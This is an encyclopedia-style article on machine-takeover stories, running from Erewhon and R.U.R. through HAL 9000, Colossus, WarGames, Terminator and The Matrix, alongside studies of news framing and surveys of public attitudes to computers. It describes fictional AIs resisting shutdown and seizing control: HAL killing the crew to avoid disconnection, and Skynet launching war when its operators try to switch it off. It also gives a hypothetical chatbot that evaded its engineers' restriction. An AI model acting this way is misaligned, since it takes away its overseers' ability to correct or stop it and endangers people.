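# AI takeover in film and news, from 2001: A Space Odyssey to the chatbots

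## Machine revolt stories before 1968 and how news framing works

An AI takeover is an imagined event in which artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control and rules, replaces or kills people. Many people first meet the idea in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills members of the crew. Scientists, politicians and heads of AI companies also discuss it in the news as a real possibility. The term "takeover story" covers both fictional and factual accounts.

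The machine revolt plot is much older than the computer, and writers had worked out its main versions by 1920. In 1946, American newspapers described one of the first electronic computers as a brain. By the time audiences saw HAL in 1968, they already knew the story, and many suspected that computers could think.

### The plot before the computer

Samuel Butler, an English writer who had read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand, described an early version of machine takeover in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator reaches a country without modern machinery, where the authorities take away his watch. He learns that centuries earlier a scholar had argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals ever had, with people breeding and feeding them. The scholar warned that even if machines had little consciousness then, they might develop more later. He convinced his readers,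 who destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was writing satire, and the danger in the book is that people will grow dependent on machines one convenience at a time, though the machines never attack anybody.

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek added the violence in *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers to the whole world. Employers replace their labourers with them, governments arm them and send them to war, and the robots then kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The word "robot" comes from this play, though the blogger Harris (2018) points out that Čapek's robots are made of synthetic organic matter and are closer to the replicants of *Blade Runner* than to metal machines.

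By the 1940s the plot was familiar enough for Isaac Asimov, an American writer of robot stories, to name the fear behind it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* traces the term "Frankenstein complex" to Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", a magazine story of March 1947. The term alludes to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a scientist makes a living creature that turns on him. Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* quotes one of Asimov's characters, who grants that the complex "has a certain justification—hence the First Law in the first place". The First Law is the built-in rule that forbids Asimov's robots to harm people. Asimov was thus teasing the fearful while conceding their point, since his robots are safe because engineers took the fear seriously. In "Little Lost Robot", the engineers have weakened the rule in a few robots, and one of those robots nearly kills somebody.

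Asimov complained in 1964 that earlier magazine writers had known only one robot plot, in which the robots "were created and destroyed their creator". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds this a little disingenuous, since Eando Binder's "I, Robot" had presented a sympathetic robot in 1939. Shelley's creature also starts out gentle and turns monstrous only after people reject it in horror. The popular version of the story mostly leaves this out, so the creature seems dangerous from the start.

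### Why uprising is the reverse of dominance

Revolt is only one of the fears people have had about intelligent machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
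| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

In their account, control links each hope to its fear, most plainly in the last pair, dominance and uprising. A machine that is to give its owner power over other people has to be strong, and it has to act with some independence, because a soldier that waits for orders at every step is not much use in a war. The machine would need the same strength and independence to overpower its owner, so dominance turns into uprising if it stops obeying. Čapek's plot follows this pattern, since the robots that exterminate humanity are the ones governments had armed to fight other people. A clerk, by contrast, can lose a job to a machine that does exactly what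 the employer wants.

Cave and Dihal argue that such images can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when the images have little to do with what the technology can do. Their scheme sorts themes in books and films, though, so it doesn't measure how many people hold each fear. Researchers later asked the British public about the eight categories to find out.

### Frames and agenda-setting

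Journalists seldom invent takeover plots, but they decide when to bring one into a story about a real machine, and people who study the news call that kind of decision framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as choosing to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", or easier to notice and remember (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). Entman (2015) writes in *Framing*, a Danish translation of the same article, that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

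Reporters can frame the same facts in different ways. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that drafts contracts, answers customers' letters and writes computer code. During testing, the chatbot once got round a restriction that its engineers had set, and the company mentions this in a technical document. Three reporters receive the same material.

| | Product launch | Threat to jobs | First step to takeover |
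|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | "New assistant drafts a contract in ten seconds" | "The chatbot that wants your desk" | "Chatbot slipped its makers' controls" |
| Leading fact | Speed and price | How many people draft contracts for a living | The episode in testing |
| Problem | Office work is slow | People will lose their wages | People may lose the power to stop such systems |
| Cause | Old software | Employers cutting costs | Companies in a race |
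| Judgment | Clever | Unfair | Reckless |
| Remedy | Try it | Retraining, labour law | Outside tests, or a halt |

All three stories could be written without a false statement. They differ in what the reporter put at the top and what the reporter left out, and Entman holds that the omissions can matter as much as what is included. Readers of the product story never learn about the test, so they have no reason to ask for the remedy in the last column.

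Some of the evidence that such choices can change minds comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the certain option. The experimenters then described the same options by deaths instead, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, and its support fell to 22 percent. Choosing between two sentences in a laboratory is very different from skimming a newspaper, and Entman warns that a frame found in a text does not necessarily sway the audience.

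Entman also places frames in the wider culture, as a stock of familiar patterns that writers and readers share. Even a passing mention can affect readers if it fits a pattern they already have in mind, which is why older fiction matters to the news. A reporter can invoke the takeover frame with the word "Frankenstein" or a picture of a robot with red eyes, without explaining how a machine might come to rule people.

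Agenda-setting is a different effect, in which heavy coverage of an issue makes the public think it is important, whatever angle reporters take. If newspapers ran all three chatbot stories every day for a month, readers might rank AI among the country's main problems even if they disagreed entirely about what was wrong. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but "is stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

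McCombs and Shaw carried out the founding test of agenda-setting during the American presidential campaign of 1968. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked each to name the most important issues. They also coded the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes over the same weeks. The correlation between the emphasis in the main news items and the voters' emphasis was .967, where 1 would be a perfect match; for minor items it was .979. Those figures are very high, but the tables cover only five named issues, and close matches are more likely with so few. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that the correlations do not prove that coverage shaped voters' priorities. Editors may follow the public's worries, or both may follow events. Most later comparisons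 gave correlations of .50 or better, which is still substantial.

### ENIAC and the "electronic brain"

Twenty-two years before HAL appeared on screen, reporters had to decide how to present a machine that almost none of their readers could picture. The US Army had paid for ENIAC, a 30-ton calculator with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, to work out artillery tables. Its builders at the University of Pennsylvania showed it to the press on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to land.

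In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine. The *New York Herald Tribune* ran "Electronic 'Brain' Computes 100-Year Problem in 2 Hours", and the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other editors chose "magic brain", "wonder brain" and "robot brain". "Giant brain", which many people now associate with early computers, does not appear among the headlines Martin reprints. The phrase caught on a little later, helped by Edmund Berkeley's book *Giant Brains* (1949).

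Hardly any of these reports used a takeover frame. They presented ENIAC as the remedy for slow arithmetic. Even the *Los Alamos Times*, which called it "a mathematical Frankenstein", meant to praise its speed and freedom from error. The brain metaphor attributed the thinking to the machine and left out the people who had told it what to calculate. The photographs had a similar effect. Newspapers passed over a group portrait of eight men responsible for ENIAC and printed pictures of small figures among walls of wires and lights, which reminded Martin of Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927).

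People who knew the machine objected at once. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace creative human thinking. John Mauchly, who co-invented it, wrote to a school pupil that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, so somebody had to work out the steps beforehand. When the London *Times* used the headline "An Electronic Brain" that November, the paper printed a letter of protest from the physicist Douglas Hartree, but British journalists kept using the term.

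Martin concludes that this coverage shaped American attitudes for decades. That is plausible, but the study covers headlines, and nobody had measured what readers thought of computers before February 1946 or straight after. Some editors also chose sober headlines, such as the *New York Times*'s "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Scientists also contributed to the exaggeration, rather than only correcting journalists. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a close reading of about 100 articles each from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* published between 1950 and 1975, concludes that AI researchers promoted the idea of the thinking machine too. In 1950, for instance, W. Grey Walter suggested in *Scientific American* that the engineers of the great computing machines had been copying their own brains without realising it.

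When companies began to buy computers in the 1950s, people applied the same metaphor to jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by the historian Charles Yood, who found boxes of cartoons and cuttings on the theme in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee for thinking, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), an office computer dismisses the entire research staff and then the head of the company. A 1961 government study of 20 firms counted only nine layoffs among 2,800 affected employees, although Yood notes that some companies moved staff elsewhere or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. The business-machine industry still took the fear of job losses seriously enough to run a public relations campaign and testify before Congress.

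### What Americans thought of computers in 1963

Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, found that Americans saw computers in two ways, and that jobs were not their main fear. In 3,000 personal interviews, a cross-section of the public heard statements about computers and said how far they agreed. Some answers treated the computer as a useful tool in fields such as business, science and the space programme, while others treated it as a thinking machine with a will of its own. Martin quotes some of the statements behind the second view, including that there is "no limit to what these machines can do" and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening".

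Lee called the two attitudes independent, meaning a person's view of the computer as a tool did not predict their view of it as a thinking machine, so someone could be both delighted with computers and uneasy about them. The favourable view was dominant. Describing the survey in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966, Lee wrote that the unease came from the idea of "some sort of science-fiction machine" that could do what people had thought only human minds could do, which made people feel inferior. It did not centre on automation and lost jobs. He gave no percentages there, so we can't tell from the article how many people felt this way. He also did not report asking anyone about a machine revolt.

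HAL cannot have caused the unease Lee measured, because the survey interviews took place in May 1963, almost five years before *2001* opened in April 1968. Lee gives the May 1963 date in Datamation, and *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) also dates the survey to 1963. Lee's best-known account of it appeared in an academic journal in 1970, which could make the survey seem to have come after the film.

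Fiction in general is harder to rule out as an influence. Americans in 1963 had grown up with robot stories, and Lee noted that most had never seen a computer and knew of computers from newspapers and television events such as election-night broadcasts. A single survey cannot separate those influences. But among college-educated respondents without technical training, those who had some contact with computers through work or acquaintances were less uneasy than those who had none. Contact may have reassured them, or people already at ease may have been more likely to end up in such jobs. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied some 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw hardly any anxiety among them and expected the public's anxiety to pass as computers became ordinary. Lee doubted that the link between contact and ease would hold once people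 without technical training were using programs that could adapt and carry on a conversation.

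## HAL 9000 and public attitudes to computers, 1968 to 1983

HAL 9000 is the kind of program that Lee had in mind. It adapts, and people use it by having conversations with it. Stanley Kubrick directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wrote it with the British science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke. Much of the film concerns black slabs that aliens have left on Earth, on the Moon and near Jupiter. The slabs push apes towards becoming human and one human towards becoming something more. HAL dominates the third of the film's four parts, where it runs the *Discovery*, a ship bound for Jupiter with astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole awake and three others in hibernation.

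### What HAL does on the ship

The trouble starts when HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon. HAL then breaks off to report that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman goes outside and retrieves the part, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. HAL proposes that they put it back and wait for it to fail. Mission Control reports that, according to its own computer, HAL is wrong. HAL, which a Humanities Institute synopsis calls "overconfident", blames human error.

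Bowman and Poole shut themselves in one of the ship's pods, where HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if the part it predicted would fail turns out to be sound. HAL watches through the window and reads their lips.

When Poole goes out to put the part back, HAL cuts off his oxygen and he drifts into space. Bowman goes after him in another pod, and while he is away HAL shuts down the life support of the three sleeping men. The film shows their deaths only through readings on a screen and the message "Life Functions Terminated". When Bowman comes back and orders HAL to open the pod bay doors, HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," and adds that it knows about the plan to disconnect it. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, climbs into HAL's memory room and removes the memory piece by piece. HAL pleads with him, loses its faculties and ends by singing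 "Daisy Bell".

### Two explanations for the killings

Nobody in the film explains why HAL reported a fault that was not there. The motive for the killings is easier to guess, because HAL acts after learning that the crew may disconnect it. Just after disconnecting HAL, Bowman learns from a recorded briefing that the mission concerns an alien object on the Moon. HAL had known this throughout the voyage, but Bowman and Poole had not. No character connects the secret with the breakdown, though a viewer could.

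In Clarke's novel, which came out in the summer of 1968, HAL breaks down because it can't reconcile its orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole with its job of reporting truthfully. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) quotes Clarke's phrase that HAL "had been living a lie". The sequel film, *2010* (1984), repeats the explanation. HAL's designer learns that the White House's National Security Council gave the contradictory orders, and protests that "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie".

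SF Encyclopedia's *2001* notes that Kubrick had no part in the sequel, so the sequel is poor evidence of what he meant in 1968. But early drafts of the script already contained the secrecy orders, according to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?*, so Clarke did not invent them afterwards to excuse HAL. Abrams, who worked through Kubrick's papers, describes how the director cut the narration and most of the explanatory scenes in the months around the release. He may well have cut the reason for HAL's behaviour with them.

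In *The Film Director as Superstar*, Joseph Gelmis asked Stanley Kubrick why the computer was more emotional than the astronauts. Kubrick replied that HAL "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility" and had a nervous breakdown. He added that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was more intelligent than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy.

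In Clarke's version, officials caused the deaths by giving the machine conflicting orders, and the obvious remedy is to avoid doing so. In Kubrick's, the machine's own personality caused them, so better orders would not help much. The first audiences saw a computer make a mistake, deny it, and kill the people who meant to switch it off, but they heard neither explanation in the cinema.

### How a killer of four came to stand for AI revolt

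HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations, as Poole points out to Bowman in the pod, and those operations include the air. If the five people on board, hundreds of millions of miles from home, lose control of HAL, they lose control of everything. HAL never tries to rule anyone and harms nobody outside the ship, but the film has the old takeover plot at the scale of a single crew. HAL kills everyone on board except Bowman, much as Čapek's robots kill every human being except one builder.

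HAL was a new kind of machine. Čapek's robots are an armed mass, while HAL is installed equipment with a friendly voice, and it is pleasant to deal with until the antenna fault. An online essay on *2001* argues that HAL's murders and disconnection together make computers look dangerous in proportion to their intelligence. The essay calls HAL arguably "the most influential single homicidal AI in cinema history" and notes that film-makers have widely imitated it.

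HAL was also easy to borrow. A journalist who wanted to suggest that a real computer might stop obeying needed only a red camera lens or the line about the pod bay doors, and a polite refusal suited an office system better than an army of robots did. These references left out the story of HAL's orders. Writers who later thought HAL a better warning than Skynet, the military AI in the Terminator films, had to put that story back.

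### What Minsky, Good and IBM contributed

Kubrick worked with 35 artists and designers, more than 25 special effects people and a staff of scientific advisers, according to a profile from the time of the production that Afflictor has reposted. Two scientists and one company come up most often in connection with HAL, but the evidence for what they did is uneven.

Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the fullest account in 2011, more than 40 years later. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalls that Kubrick first came to him to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick concluded that human animators did better work, and artists drew HAL's flickering displays by hand. Kubrick then invited Minsky to the studio, where Minsky declined a game of chess and answered questions, including whether computers would speak coherently by 2001.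 Minsky replied that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand much of what they said.

Marvin Minsky, one of the leading AI researchers of the day, did not expect a HAL by 2001 and told Stanley Kubrick so. He was in no position to object to the character, because Kubrick would not tell him the plot and he "didn't know much about HAL", as he says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*. The only thing on screen that he claimed as his own was the design of the pod's hands. In *I created part of 2001*, he says that he drew them on the back of an envelope and Kubrick built them exactly like that. By 2014 he was more encouraging about HAL. In the BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018), he attributes the absence of machines as intelligent as people to a lack of money and researchers.

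I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. In 1965 he published a paper of speculations about the first "ultraintelligent machine", and his Guardian obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, suggests that this made him the obvious person for Kubrick to consult. It seems certain that Good advised Kubrick, but none of the accounts of his life cited here record what he told him. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he travelled to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific issues. Kubrick worked in England and had finished filming the actors by then, so a visit that year came too late to affect most of HAL's scenes. A Virginia Tech blog post says that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", and the evidence does not support a much firmer claim.

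Clarke wrote in the novel that Minsky and Good had shown in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains by letting networks of artificial nerve cells generate themselves. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes the passage and reports that Good later wished Clarke had said the 1990s.

IBM's part is the best documented because Kubrick wrote memos. On 22 September 1965 he asked his colleague Roger Caras for "a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon, and wondered whether IBM could lend one from its English staff. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces the memo. IBM proposed a design for Athena, HAL's predecessor in the script, but Kubrick turned it down. Abrams explains that he wanted something simpler, a room with devices that actors could handle in action scenes.

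Eleven months later Kubrick grew worried. In a memo of 31 August 1966, which the BFI also quotes, he asked Caras whether the company knew that the story was largely about a "psychotic computer". By then he had shot the actors' scenes. Caras telephoned IBM's director of public relations and told him that HAL causes human deaths. Caras reported that the company had no objection as long as nobody associated its name with the "equipment failure". Abrams adds that IBM had its logos taken off the *Discovery*'s instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film. The logo still appears briefly elsewhere in the film, according to Gizmodo's *Dear IBM, Your Computer's Psychotic*.

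Each letter of HAL comes one place before the matching letter of IBM in the alphabet. Kubrick and Clarke both denied planning this, and said the name came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic". Leonard Wheat, whom Abrams cites, puts the odds against a coincidence at 8,788 to 1. That figure holds only if someone picked the three letters at random, and writers rarely name characters that way. Intended or not, the match linked HAL to the best-known computer company in the world.

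### What critics and audiences made of it in 1968

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in Washington on 2 April 1968. According to a book cited in The Space Review's *Fifty years after the future arrived* (2018), people were "streaming" out of the cinema before the end. Kubrick cut 19 minutes from the film three days later. Gelmis writes that most of its young admirers thought it a prophetic masterpiece, while its detractors praised the effects but found the drama confusing and pretentious.

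Reviewers responded strongly to HAL, mainly as a character. Some complained that the computer was more interesting than the astronauts. Kubrick thought this missed the point, since HAL was the central figure of that part of the film and would obviously have had the best role if a human had played it. Others wrote about the voice, for which Kubrick had replaced the American actor Martin Balsam with Douglas Rain, a Canadian with a blander accent. The *Los Angeles Times* called HAL "a rather epicene talking computer", and *Newsweek* compared its behaviour to a lovers' quarrel between men. In the *Christian Science Monitor*, John Allen came closer to describing a takeover threat when he called HAL a "destructive mechanical version of the superman" and compared it to Hitler. Abrams picked out these isolated phrases for a study of HAL's Jewish and German associations, so they are weak evidence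 of how often critics saw a warning about computers.

Ordinary viewers of *2001* seem to have come out more hopeful than frightened. In *'Dear Mr. Kubrick'*, Krämer (2009) started from the usual story that the film failed at first and that young people on drugs then rescued it. He changed his mind after going through boxes of letters that cinemagoers had sent to the director in the late 1960s. Some correspondents rejected the film. One mother demanded her $3.50 back because it had bored her children to sleep before *Winnie the Pooh* came on. A larger group asked what the film meant, and the largest group celebrated it. An eleven-year-old boy said he had decided to become a spacecraft designer. One correspondent thanked Kubrick for a glimpse of "what terror and beauty may await us", but most wrote about rebirth, God and human potential.

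Krämer found it astonishing that the people who wrote to Kubrick read the film so optimistically, when later critics dwell on its murderous computer. Only one of the passages he quotes mentions HAL by name. In it, a viewer in Buenos Aires joked that HAL had directed the film, then decided that HAL would have done it better. Krämer grants that people who write to a director are an unusual group, but the takings also suggest a wide audience. The film earned $8.5 million in rentals (the distributor's share of ticket sales) from only 125 cinemas in 1968, and another $6 million the next year. By 1972 it was among the 20 highest-grossing films ever in the United States.

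### The surveys of 1971 and 1975

Any effect HAL had on public attitudes to computers might appear in surveys from the following years. In a 1971 survey by *Time* magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies, a body for computing professionals, 54 percent of adults surveyed agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 percent disagreed. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports these figures and compares them with its own. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), which probably reports on the same 1971 survey, summarizes the general mood in its title.

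The magazine *Creative Computing* ran its own survey from February to July 1975, and 843 people in the United States and Germany responded. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each of several statements from the survey, with the 1971 figure where the magazine gave one.

| Statement | Adults, 1971 | Adults, 1975 | Young people, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 54 | 37 | 40 |
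| Credit rating data banks are a worthwhile use of computers | 75 | 64 | 64 |
| A person today cannot escape the influence of computers | | 92 | 67 |
| Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | | 63 | 40 |
| Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe | | 73 | 61 |
| People make mistakes, but computers are mostly error free | | 67 | 72 |

People appeared to have grown less afraid that computers would dehumanize them and more suspicious of credit files. David Ahl, who wrote up the results, concluded that the public was remarkably optimistic and did not feel particularly threatened, though the young felt more threatened than their elders. The magazine does not mention the irony in the last row. HAL blames human error for its own mistake, and seven years later two thirds of the adults took much the same view of real computers, which the magazine marked as the correct answer.

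However, the comparison with 1971 is weak. The 1971 survey covered Americans, and the 1975 survey added Germans. About a third of the 1975 respondents had training or experience with computers, which was far from typical. Ahl writes that 36 percent were young people or students, but the results list 543 young people and 300 adults, so the share was 64 percent. Creative Computing also printed the questionnaire as a classroom exercise, in which each pupil filled in one copy and interviewed an adult for another. If the magazine gathered its own answers in a similar way, the adults were mostly people a pupil could easily find.

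Ahl opens by asking whether people saw the computer as "Monster or savior? Slave or dictator?", but none of the 17 statements was about whether a computer could think, disobey or act on its own. A Canadian survey from the early 1970s came closer to these questions. Government of Canada (1972) reports that 16 percent of respondents saw the computer as an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of those thought it more intelligent than the average person. About one in five called it "another appliance". This suggests that about four years after HAL appeared, few Canadians saw real computers as anything like it, but without an earlier Canadian survey it is impossible to tell whether the number had risen or fallen.

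### Australia in 1983

The survey that looks most like evidence of growing fear is P. R. Morrison's 1983 repeat of Lee's study in Australia. Lee's main finding was that people saw the computer as a beneficial tool, while Morrison's was a cluster of worries about lost jobs, dehumanization, unreliable machines and their power over people's lives. But Morrison's respondents were all students at the University of New England in New South Wales, according to Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*. Lee had interviewed a cross-section of the American public.

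Both researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The "main finding" in each case is the first factor, which accounts for the most variation between respondents. Morrison's result therefore means that the students differed most in how worried they were, not that most of them were worried.

In April 1984 Noble and O'Connor put similar questions to users of the same university's new computerized library catalogue, and 271 people gave usable answers. Distrust again came out as the first factor, but most respondents evidently rejected one of the statements behind it, that computers "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter". That statement is about as close to HAL as any in these questionnaires. The average answer to it was 5.7 on a scale where low numbers meant agreement, compared with 1.8 for the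 statement that computers were very important to the space programme. Almost 96 percent accepted the new catalogue.

### Why the surveys cannot isolate HAL

To measure the film's effect, researchers would have needed to ask similar groups of people the same questions before and after April 1968, and to record who had seen the film. Even then, people who were already curious or uneasy about computers might have been more likely to see it. Randomly assigning people to watch the film or not would have dealt with that problem. None of the surveys came close to either design. Lee's interviews took place five years before the film opened, too early to serve as a close baseline. Morrison's students answered 15 years after it opened, when many people had encountered computers at work or disputed a computer-generated bill.

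The worries people reported had more to do with those encounters than with spaceships. In January 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* covered a Harris poll in which 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, and 80 percent believed that computers made it easier to get hold of confidential information improperly. That last concern was about people misusing computers that worked as instructed.

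## Films of machine takeover from Colossus to The Matrix, 1970 to 1999

HAL controls one ship and kills four people, but in the best-known takeover films of the next three decades, machines gain control of nuclear missiles or the whole human race. Dangerous computers had appeared in films before 1968. The Conversation (2024), summarizing a study of more than 50 films, lists the evil supercomputers in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and *Alphaville* (1965) among HAL's predecessors. The later takeover films mostly added an explanation of how a machine could gain so much power, which is usually that people give it away.

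| Film | What the machine is for | Why it endangers people | How it gains power | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* (1968) | Running a spaceship | The crew plan to disconnect it | It already controls the ship | Yes, one survivor disconnects it |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Controlling American nuclear missiles | It decides that ruling people is the way to prevent war | The president hands it the missiles, and it joins up with a Soviet computer | No |
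| *WarGames* (1983) | Simulating nuclear war and launching the missiles | It cannot tell a game from a war | Officials install it in place of missile crews | Yes, it learns that nobody can win |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Running American defences | It judges all people to be a threat | The military connects it to everything | Only after a nuclear war |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | The same | Its operators try to switch it off | The military gives it the bombers and missiles | Perhaps, by destroying the research behind it |
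| *The Matrix* (1999) | The film does not explain | It is at war with people and needs them for energy | It wins the war and traps people's minds in a simulation | Not by the end of the film |

### How the machines get their power

*Colossus* begins with the American president handing control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer inside a mountain. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it off so that no enemy can tamper with it, but this also prevents its owners from switching it off. Colossus soon detects a similar machine in the Soviet Union and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments give in. Forbin built Colossus to prevent war, and it concludes that it can do this best by ruling everybody. It has people executed, keeps Forbin under constant watch and promises to end famine and disease.

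This exaggerated the real situation. American air defence had relied on networked computers since the late 1950s, but people still decided whether to launch a weapon. People also control the launch at the beginning of *WarGames*, but some missile officers refuse to turn their keys in an exercise, so officials replace them with a computer. According to the film blog post *AMMC #2*, the computer gets the weapons because people "can't be trusted to reliably pull the trigger".

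The other half of the plot starts with a home computer. A teenager called David Lightman, played by Matthew Broderick, uses it and a telephone line to look for unreleased video games. He finds one named "Global Thermonuclear War" and starts to play, not knowing that he has reached the computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command. As KQED summarizes it, nobody has told the computer they are only playing. It carries on after Lightman hangs up, shows the generals a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and begins working out the launch codes. In the end Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then tries every nuclear strategy it knows and gives up.

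The computer in *WarGames* nearly kills millions of people by pursuing the aim it was built with, without any grudge or desire to rule. The film is therefore more about loss of control than rebellion. This also makes the computer less like HAL, or at least less like the HAL that Kubrick described, whose problem was pride.

In a speech in March 1983, less than three months before *WarGames* opened, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to develop weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The weapons would have had minutes to work, so computers would have had to make many of the decisions. Opponents named the plan "Star Wars" after the 1977 film. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces some of the speech's language to a council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle.

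In *The Terminator*, which opened in October 1984, a soldier from the future describes Skynet, a defence computer "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". Skynet decides that all people are a threat, including those on its own side, and starts a nuclear war. When the survivors are about to defeat it in 2029, it sends a robot assassin, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before she can have him. *Colossus* had put a computer in charge of the missiles 14 years earlier, so James Cameron, the director, did not need Reagan's plan for high-technology missile defence to give him the idea. But audiences had been hearing about such defences for a year and a half when his film opened.

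Cameron changed the motive in *Terminator 2*. Skynet now becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russians will fire back and kill its enemies at home. The war kills three billion people. Skynet therefore acts for much the same reason as HAL, but it controls a nuclear arsenal rather than one spacecraft. The sequel is more hopeful than the first film because its heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, and the ending leaves open whether the war will come.

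By 1999 the Cold War was over and many people had the internet at home. The Conversation's summary links fears to video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, but calls the underlying fear of AI "remarkably consistent". In *The Matrix*, the machines have already won. People once blocked out the sun to cut off the machines' power, and the machines then began growing human beings for energy and keeping their minds in a computer simulation of 1999. The hero is a programmer and hacker, and rebels enter and leave the simulation by telephone. At the end he can beat the programs that police it, but most people are still trapped in the simulation.

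### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

*WarGames* had a traceable effect on a government. It opened on Friday, 3 June 1983, and President Reagan saw it at Camp David the next day, according to the Reagan Library's list of films shown to him. He saw it so soon because Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' Saturday dinners. Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers that everybody was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor replied that he had once made a payphone work with the ring from a drinks can, as Lightman does in the film.

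On the following Wednesday, 8 June, Reagan met members of his cabinet, military and security officials and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new missile and the arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Reagan put down his index cards and told them the plot of *WarGames* at length, while some of the legislators tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's link to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later Vessey told Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

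Reagan's words don't make clear which part of the film worried him. Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking whether somebody could break into the military's computers, and Vessey evidently understood the question that way. New America prints this interpretation inside quotation marks, as though Reagan had said it. But Weinberg understood Nancy Reagan's very similar question to be about a malfunctioning computer that almost causes a nuclear disaster.

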